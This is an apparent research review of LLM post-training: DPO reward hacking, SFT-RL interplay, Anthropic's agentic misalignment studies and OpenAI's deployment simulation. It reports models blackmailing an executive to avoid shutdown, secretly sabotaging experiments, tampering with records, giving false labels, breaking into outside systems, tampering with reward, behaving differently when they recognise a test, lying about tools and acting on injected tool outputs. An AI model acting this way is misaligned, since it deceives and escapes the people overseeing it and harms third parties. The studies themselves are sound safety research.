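- In Type II reward hacking, a good answer that appears rarely loses by luck, and training makes it less likely, even if the starting model already preferred it.

They proved that DPO and several related methods are vulnerable to both. For any dataset size, there are cases with just three possible answers in which these methods have at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 (Type I) or 0.1 (Type II) on a scale from 0 to 1. The Type II result holds even when the starting model is already the best available policy.

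The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent either problem, because it measures distance from the starting model rather than from the data. If the starting model gives three answers equal probability, the penalty for moving towards the one with almost no data is no larger than for moving towards the one with plenty. Rashidinejad and Tian's alternative trains more cautiously where the data are thin and gradually changes labels that look untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests.

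Type II is especially relevant to mismatch between stages. A developer may use varied SFT data and then a much narrower preference dataset, with only a few comparisons for some kinds of request. The final stage can then undo good behaviour the model learned earlier. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and its 10% probability applies to specially constructed cases, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens in real training.

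### When another model should write the pairs

Having the starting model write both answers in each preference pair keeps the data close to that model, but whether this helps seems to depend on how much training the model has already had. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these on-policy pairs with off-policy pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. The off-policy pairs worked better for a lightly fine-tuned Mistral 7B, but worse for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had been fine-tuned much more.

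Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and distribution shift. The larger model writes better answers, but they are less like the policy's own. On a similarity measure that runs from 0 to about 1, the policy's answers usually score above 0.9 and those from other models usually score below 0.6. A weak model has more to gain from better answers, and the researchers think the shift harms a lightly trained one less. The three models come from different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of earlier training.

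InCo-DPO is a compromise between on-policy and off-policy data in which the stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy writes the rest. Those few tokens can make a difference because an answer that starts well tends to end well. In the paper's data, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole answer, though some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which slightly inflates the correlation. InCo-DPO did better than either on-policy or off-policy pairs, and Gemma reached a win rate of 60.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

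The two-round example suggests that outside help would be most useful on uncovered requests. Both of the model's answers to these requests are bad 49% of the time, and in those cases even a perfect reward model can't choose a good one. A stronger model could supply a good answer. Wang and colleagues report overall benchmark scores, which don't show whether InCo-DPO helps most on poorly covered requests.

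### Why SFT scores can mislead

Separate teams often handle supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, and the SFT team tries to hand over the model with the best score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and measuring them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

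In these experiments, two methods raised the SFT score without improving the final model. The first was training repeatedly on the same examples. With Mistral NeMo 12B, for example, the SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but the final score stopped improving after two. The second was choosing the shortest solutions. These were closer to what the model would have written already, so it learned them quickly but gained less from reinforcement learning. This is another reason not to choose training answers mainly for their familiarity to the model.

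A better predictor was the chance of getting a problem right at least once in 64 attempts. The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their final scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | Ordinary SFT score | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
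| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The ordinary score is still useful, since correlations of 0.7 or more are fairly strong. The study covers only mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so its findings may not apply to essays or advice.

The way reinforcement learning works on such tasks helps explain the result. In a common method, the model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and training compares their rewards. If all of them are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, give the chance of a useful mixture for a model that succeeds with probability p:

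P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of eight, a prompt with a 30% success rate gives a useful mixture of successes and failures 94% of the time. This falls to 8% at a success rate of 1% or 99%, and to less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%.

This can widen or narrow a gap. If the model succeeds on 99% of covered requests and 30% of uncovered ones, most of the useful groups will come from the uncovered requests, provided the developer includes them at this stage. But if the model almost never succeeds on the uncovered requests, it may keep improving on everything else but not on those.

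### Whether compounding has been demonstrated

The kind of compounding in the two-round example is still an inference. Researchers could test it directly by training four models, one for each combination of representative or skewed prompts at the SFT and preference stages. If the errors compound, skewing both stages should do more harm than the sum of the harms from skewing each one alone. None of the studies here ran this test with real user requests, but several changed the data at one stage and measured the result after the next. The early differences sometimes persisted, sometimes narrowed and sometimes reversed.

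#### Early gaps that persisted

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most direct controlled test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic problems with different background stories and trained small models from scratch. One type of story appeared with problems of every difficulty, while another appeared only with the simplest problems. They varied how common the second type was, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each type of story.

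When the rarer story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems set in it. At 1% or more it succeeded, even on the hardest problems. So a balanced later stage made up for low coverage in pretraining, but not for coverage near zero. The 1% threshold probably doesn't carry over to real assistants. These models had only 100 million parameters, and 1% of their 10 billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million tokens, far more than most fine-tuning sets have for a rare request.

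Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar limit in three small language models. Some could perform every step of a task separately but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not help them. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

Differences in the SFT answers can also persist through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and Li fine-tuned one model on varied correct solutions and another on similar ones from the same pool, then gave both the same reinforcement learning on 384 kinds of puzzle. On the 321 kinds that SFT had not included, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. This is strong evidence that an SFT choice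 can affect the final model, although it comes from single training runs. The study tested variety in the answers, so it doesn't show what happens when the mix of requests is wrong. Anthropic has also tested persistence through reinforcement learning, in models that act as agents.

#### A gap that seemed to widen

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models with or without worked reasoning, then put them through SFT and reinforcement learning. In what looks like a clear case of compounding, they report that the advantage of pretraining with reasoning "widens at every stage", from 9.3 points after SFT to nearly 19 after reinforcement learning.

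These figures compare different things, however. The 9.3 points are an average over several models and SFT datasets, while the later figure compares only the strongest model with the weakest. Their published scores also allow a fairer comparison, using the same two models and the same tests at both points:

| Tests | Gap after SFT | Gap after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 21.9 points | 18.8 points |
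| Science and general knowledge (three tests) | 17.9 points | 18.5 points |
| Code (one test) | 25.1 points | 19.3 points |

In this comparison, the early advantage was large and lasted through reinforcement learning, which narrowed the gap in mathematics and code but left it almost unchanged in science. Even with twice as much SFT data, the weaker model scored below every model pretrained on reasoning data.

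#### Gaps that later training narrowed

SFT can damage abilities that its data don't exercise, and reinforcement learning can restore some of them. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They tracked its scores on six benchmarks outside the training data, including these three:

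| Benchmark | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

On average, reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the lost performance, but instruction following hardly improved. This matters for an assistant because the instruction-following benchmark is the closest to everyday requests about format and length. A smaller Qwen model recovered only about a third of its average loss.

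How much reinforcement learning can repair also depends on when SFT stops. Jin and colleagues studied one card game in more detail and found that reinforcement learning helped only if the model already solved roughly 40–80% of the ordinary puzzles. This fits the formula for mixed groups, since the model learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning could not undo severe overfitting.

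Other studies disagree about how often the best SFT model is still the best after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its lead could shrink, disappear or reverse when the models received the same reinforcement learning. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the strongest SFT method usually remained the best on unfamiliar tasks, although a weaker one often gained more. In biology models, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT helped most on data unlike the training set.

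Better prompts at the preference stage can also help. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers had the same SFT model answer either real chat prompts or synthetic ones, then trained it on the resulting pairs. Training with the real prompts gave better results on other real prompts from the same source. The study didn't vary the SFT data, so it can't show whether better preference prompts make up for poor SFT prompts.

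*Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO on prompts the model had already seen in SFT with DPO on new prompts. New prompts worked slightly better, and the best mixture contained both. The new and reused prompts came from the same sources and probably had similar gaps, so this result is about reusing prompts, not about training on an unrepresentative mix.

Repeating the whole preference stage doesn't necessarily make errors grow if the developer collects new comparisons each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model and found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the proxy reward models improved, with the gains levelling off after about three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve. The gold model could judge every new answer in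 these simulations, but a developer who collects comparisons only on prompts sent after release may learn nothing new about the requests users have stopped making.

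## When behaviour is trained in chat and the model is used as an agent

Safety training based on chats may contain no examples of a model acting on its own with tools. Anthropic found this gap in the training of its Claude 4 models and published a detailed account of its attempts to fix it.

The problem appeared in 2025, when Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated office work, giving them harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%, and models from several other companies did so about as often. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for behaviour in which a model chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for.

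These rates aren't estimates of how often a model would do this in real use. The researchers deliberately closed off the ethical options, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation at the time. But the same models normally refuse harmful requests, so their good behaviour in chat had not carried over to this setting.

### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's search for the cause. They started with three hypotheses:

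- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
- The model was generalising badly from other parts of its training, such as the data meant to improve its capabilities.
- The safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the helpfulness and safety data came from ordinary chats without agentic tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

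The evidence against the first hypothesis is fairly good. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, describes a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, using mainly the alignment data. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If training on those data had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. A small, early improvement is about what to expect from data that had little to do with the test.

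The second hypothesis is harder to rule out. Kutasov and colleagues argue against it partly on the grounds that the models kept improving during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they couldn't have shown damage from training on other skills. The success of the later fixes doesn't show the original cause either. A more direct test would be to repeat Claude 4's full training with agentic safety data included from the start.

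Anthropic has since put more weight on faulty training as the cause of other failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating, or that a model can't solve without cheating, as disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, it attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, behaving worse than it had before this training and worse than several released models. A gap in safety data could therefore explain most of the blackmail while bad rewards explain other problems, and one model could have both faults.

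### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Research outside Anthropic also suggests that safety training in chat doesn't reliably carry over to tool use. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that all six sometimes refused a harmful request in their written answer but made the forbidden tool call anyway. They found 219 such cases even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) emphasised safety.

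*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models whose internals the paper examined, the signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so a weakened refusal signal can't be the whole explanation.

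Some chat training does transfer to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training three models to refuse in text also reduced their harmful tool calls, while they still made 95–99% of harmless ones. The same approach worked less well in four other models, two of which also stopped using tools for harmless requests.

Training on the missing situations can help. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers first trained models to handle harmful requests from users. This also made the models better at resisting malicious text returned by a tool, but they still missed some of it. Adding malicious tool outputs to the training gave the best scores on both of the study's tests. Anthropic tried a similar approach, with a less encouraging result.

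### Falling back on pretraining

A model relies largely on its pretraining in situations that its fine-tuning data don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues propose that, in cases of agentic misalignment, the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and draws on its pretraining to continue it as such stories usually go. Its expectations about AI characters probably come partly from science fiction, in which many of them behave badly.

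In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model acted less like that character when the name changed. The model still misbehaved quite often when the name was Claude, so this can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

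In a second experiment, the team tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They generated 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The researchers trained a pretrained model on them, then fine-tuned it on a generic set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one fine-tuned on the same chats without the stories.

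Larger amounts of this kind of text had a larger effect. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related series of experiments, the rate was still falling when the documents totalled 350 million tokens.

These results show that a developer can improve an agent's behaviour without changing the fine-tuning data. They are weaker evidence that the original model was continuing a story, because the new stories might have taught it good conduct regardless of what caused the bad conduct. Removing stories about dangerous AIs from the pretraining data would test more directly whether the model was continuing a story. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which stories are needed. Many of theirs showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might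 work.

### Training close to the test

The obvious way to fill the gap was to add training examples that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, which are scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one type, the AI could sabotage a competing AI's work. The researchers sampled answers, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

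Training on examples that all showed the right action in very similar situations lowered the average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, a reward model for chat training, worked even worse. The team thinks this model was a poor judge of behaviour in such scenarios. If so, the same gap had affected both the policy, which had not learned how to behave as an agent, and the reward model, which had not learned to recognise good behaviour by one.

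Better answers made a much bigger difference. The team sampled new answers using extra instructions, such as to be honest about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The model resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it more often explained its ethical reasons. These reasons appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. The best version reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

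### Advice that worked as well as practice

The team then tried data that looked much less like the test. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disconnect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, but discusses an earlier accident, suggests faster ways to get approval, and recommends that the operations and leadership teams decide together.

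Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the best result from training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, answers filtered for good behaviour (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasons (about 30M tokens) | 3% |
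| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasons (85M tokens) | 1% |
| Difficult advice (3M tokens) | 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Each of the last two rows shows the result of leaving out one step in preparing the advice data. In the first step, Claude revised the prompts, partly to make them sound more like real users, for example by removing unnatural introductions and background that a real person wouldn't bother to give. Leaving this out made no measurable difference. In the second, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, training on the advice data was hardly better than no additional training.

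The comparison between honeypots and advice isn't a clean test of whether examples closer to the test work better, because the two datasets also differed in their answers. This makes it hard to tell whether the results conflict with the diagnosis, as they seem to. If the problem was that the training data didn't cover agents, the examples closest to the test should have been the best remedy. But as Kutasov and colleagues describe the honeypot data, its answers didn't go through the final rewriting that made the advice data so effective. Before that rewriting, both sets of answers came from a model with extra instructions to behave well, and training on the honeypots reduced the rate to 3%, while training on the advice reduced it only to 19%. The honeypot set was about ten times as large, which may account for some of this difference. Rewriting both sets of answers in the same way and training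 on equal amounts of each would help show how much the prompts mattered.

In the 2025 simulations, the original models often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. They needed training to act on that judgement, not practice with email or an explanation of why blackmail is wrong. Training on answers that carefully apply a principle to someone else's dilemma may make them more likely to do so. This fits the finding that varied fine-tuning data can replace a close match when the model already has the required skill. Training on advice would probably help less with malicious tool outputs, where the model has to recognise a threat that rarely comes up in chat.

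#### Better on the test than elsewhere

Kutasov and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour than the three tests. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Training on data similar to a test is therefore risky even when it works. A developer who relies on the test to detect a problem could bring the score close to zero while leaving most of the problem in place. An ordinary held-out split of the training data has the same weakness.

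Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

An independent benchmark found a difference in the same direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 35 new scenarios for agents in seven industries and collected 25 responses to each from ten models. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of its responses and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. The other eight models ranged from 4.2% to 62.1%, and Sonnet 4.5 did better than most of them. These comparisons can't show what the honeypot training contributed, because the models also differ in many other ways.

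Some of Sonnet 4.5's success on the original test may also have depended on recognising it as a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4's rate was 79%, so test awareness seems to account for only a small part of the improvement.

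### Changing the context but not the request

Anthropic also tested how much the context of a request matters by changing everything around the user's message while leaving the message alone.

Most of the reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safety training, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these environments. The model never needed the tools and was always talking to a person. Even so, mixing in the altered environments made its scores on the honeypot tests improve faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" in their main account, although their introduction describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial.

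One possible explanation is that the original data gave the model a misleading cue. If safety examples never include tools, a model can learn to behave safely only when the prompt contains no tools, and nothing in those examples will correct it. Adding unused tools to the examples removes this cue. Varying the command names in the Sokoban experiments worked in a similar way. Anthropic changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

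Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for custom assistants on two public platforms. Each prompt contained about five rules on average, such as which topics to avoid or what format to use. The researchers had Claude write roughly ten user messages for each prompt, half of which conflicted with its rules. GPT-4o then answered the messages with access to tools such as web search.

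They then fine-tuned several small models on about 151,000 examples, including these. The models followed the system prompt modestly but consistently better than models trained on the same number of examples with generic system prompts. Adding DPO, with rule-breaking answers as the rejected ones, produced larger gains.

The training also helped with agent tasks. Mu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the easiest part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads contain malicious instructions:

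| Model | User tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| After the improved SFT | 31.8% | 0.9% |
| After the improved SFT and DPO | 28.2% | 0.0% |

The SFT mix also contained other tool-use data and examples of malicious instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to realistic system prompts alone. But the study also showed that context matters. Models that followed an instruction in the user's message didn't always follow the same kind of instruction in the system prompt, and training them specifically to do so helped.

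### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Later reinforcement learning could undo these gains. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- One had only generic fine-tuning on chat and agent tasks, with a small amount of safety data.
- One had first trained on documents about the constitution, followed by the same generic fine-tuning.
- One had trained on the documents and then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
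- One had trained on the documents and then on good answers to questions about its values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on environments that target harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in actively behaving well. The test was demanding in one respect, because the researchers chose environments that gave the weakest version a good chance to catch up.

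But training for harmlessness is unlikely to erode good behaviour. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning on coding or other difficult tasks, which puts more pressure on a model to succeed at any cost. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and they say good reinforcement learning is still needed.

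### Failures in newer models

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this applies only to the scenarios they tested. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why some methods work, and warn that other developers' models might respond differently.

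Lynch and colleagues looked for and found new failures in models from several developers, including recent Claude models. In one scenario, an AI company asks a model to run an experiment on another AI after the model has objected on welfare grounds. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, though both always told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20. In another, a company founder tries to hide a suspicious payment. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in none.

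Claude models also gave false labels when they disapproved of how a label would be used. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether another model had obeyed an instruction that it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time when told that an honest answer would help train future models not to refuse, but only 3% of the time when the researchers reversed the consequence.

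The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against particular models, so these rates can't be used to rank the models or predict how often such failures happen in use. In the experiment and labelling cases, unlike the blackmail case, the models had recognised an ethical problem and then acted on their own judgement when they could have openly refused. More practice at ethical reasoning wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and might encourage it unless the training also covered when a model should leave the decision to someone else. None of these studies tested that possibility.

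More serious failures occurred on real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, although Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to all its production models since Opus 4.5.

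Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task and were too willing to cause harm to complete it. It couldn't identify a single cause. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning on a test outside the training data, which suggests that broader coverage helped.

The company's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Test designers can miss the same situations as the people who choose the training data, which is one reason to test models on replays of recorded agent sessions as well as on invented ones.

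## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour after release

Before releasing a model, a developer can have it respond to conversations that users had with the previous model, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well it predicts misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026.

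### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and remove everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next answer under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
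4. Have an AI grader check each answer for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others covered deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All are rare. Fabricated facts, the most common category in GPT-5.4's traffic, appeared in about 0.3% of answers. The same grader labels the replayed and the real answers, so a good forecast shows only that a developer can predict the grader's labels, which could themselves be wrong.

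The sample also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. They measured behaviour after release on the same filtered traffic, so the results don't show how well the method works for the users and tasks they left out.

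### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI reports in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). The set consists of production prompts that earlier models answered badly, and it covers nine of the harmful-content categories. For the other forecast, they used the previous model's rates unchanged.

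#### Predicting whether a rate would rise or fall

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the production rate of one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Both sets of prompts came from real users, so this is fairly good evidence that a representative sample predicts changes better than one chosen for difficulty.

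Extremism accounts for much of the gap, though. No model failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change in all three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation's correct predictions for extremism also relied on very few answers, since each forecast a rate of 1.3 per 100,000, which would be only two or three flagged answers in a sample of 200,000. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

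#### Predicting how often misbehaviour would occur

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because any sensible forecast will get the order roughly right when some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2.

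The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
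| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools, such as inventing a search result, would triple. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

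Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score gives common behaviours more weight, and the simulation's worse predictions for fabricated facts cancelled out its better predictions for lying about tools. The simulation would still have been slightly behind if calculator hacking had been left out.

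The simulation did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 out of 11. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But choosing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories these will be.

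#### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules before seeing the results. They filed the original forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found and corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison.

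| Forecasts | Closer than assuming no change | p-value | Closer than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. So the only forecasts that the team finished before release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The difficult prompts were also a fairly weak baseline for predicting rates, because the researchers converted scores on them into production rates by fitting a line for each category to data from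 just three earlier models.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. This is limited evidence that the method would find other behaviours, because calculator hacking was fairly common and the researchers ran the search afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 production conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the search reliably finds anything that occurs at least ten times, it is unlikely to have missed a new behaviour with a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

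### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations changed after release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = conversation factor × environment factor

- The conversation factor is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, divided by its rate when it answers its own. The model and the replay software are the same in both.
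- The environment factor is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own conversations in the replay, divided by its rate in production. The model and the conversations are the same in both.

The factors can partly cancel. If one is 2 and the other is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right.

Differences in the conversations never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed that mismatch. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may return something different when the developer replays the conversation.

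This shows a serious limit of checks that compare only prompts. Some of the misbehaviour rates were badly wrong when GPT-5.4 answered its own conversations, even though the two sets of prompts were identical and would match perfectly on any score that compares them.

The same could happen with training data that contain the right requests but the wrong system prompt, tools or settings. Replaying a released model's own conversations is a useful check on the replay's accuracy, because the developer can compare the results with what the model did in production.

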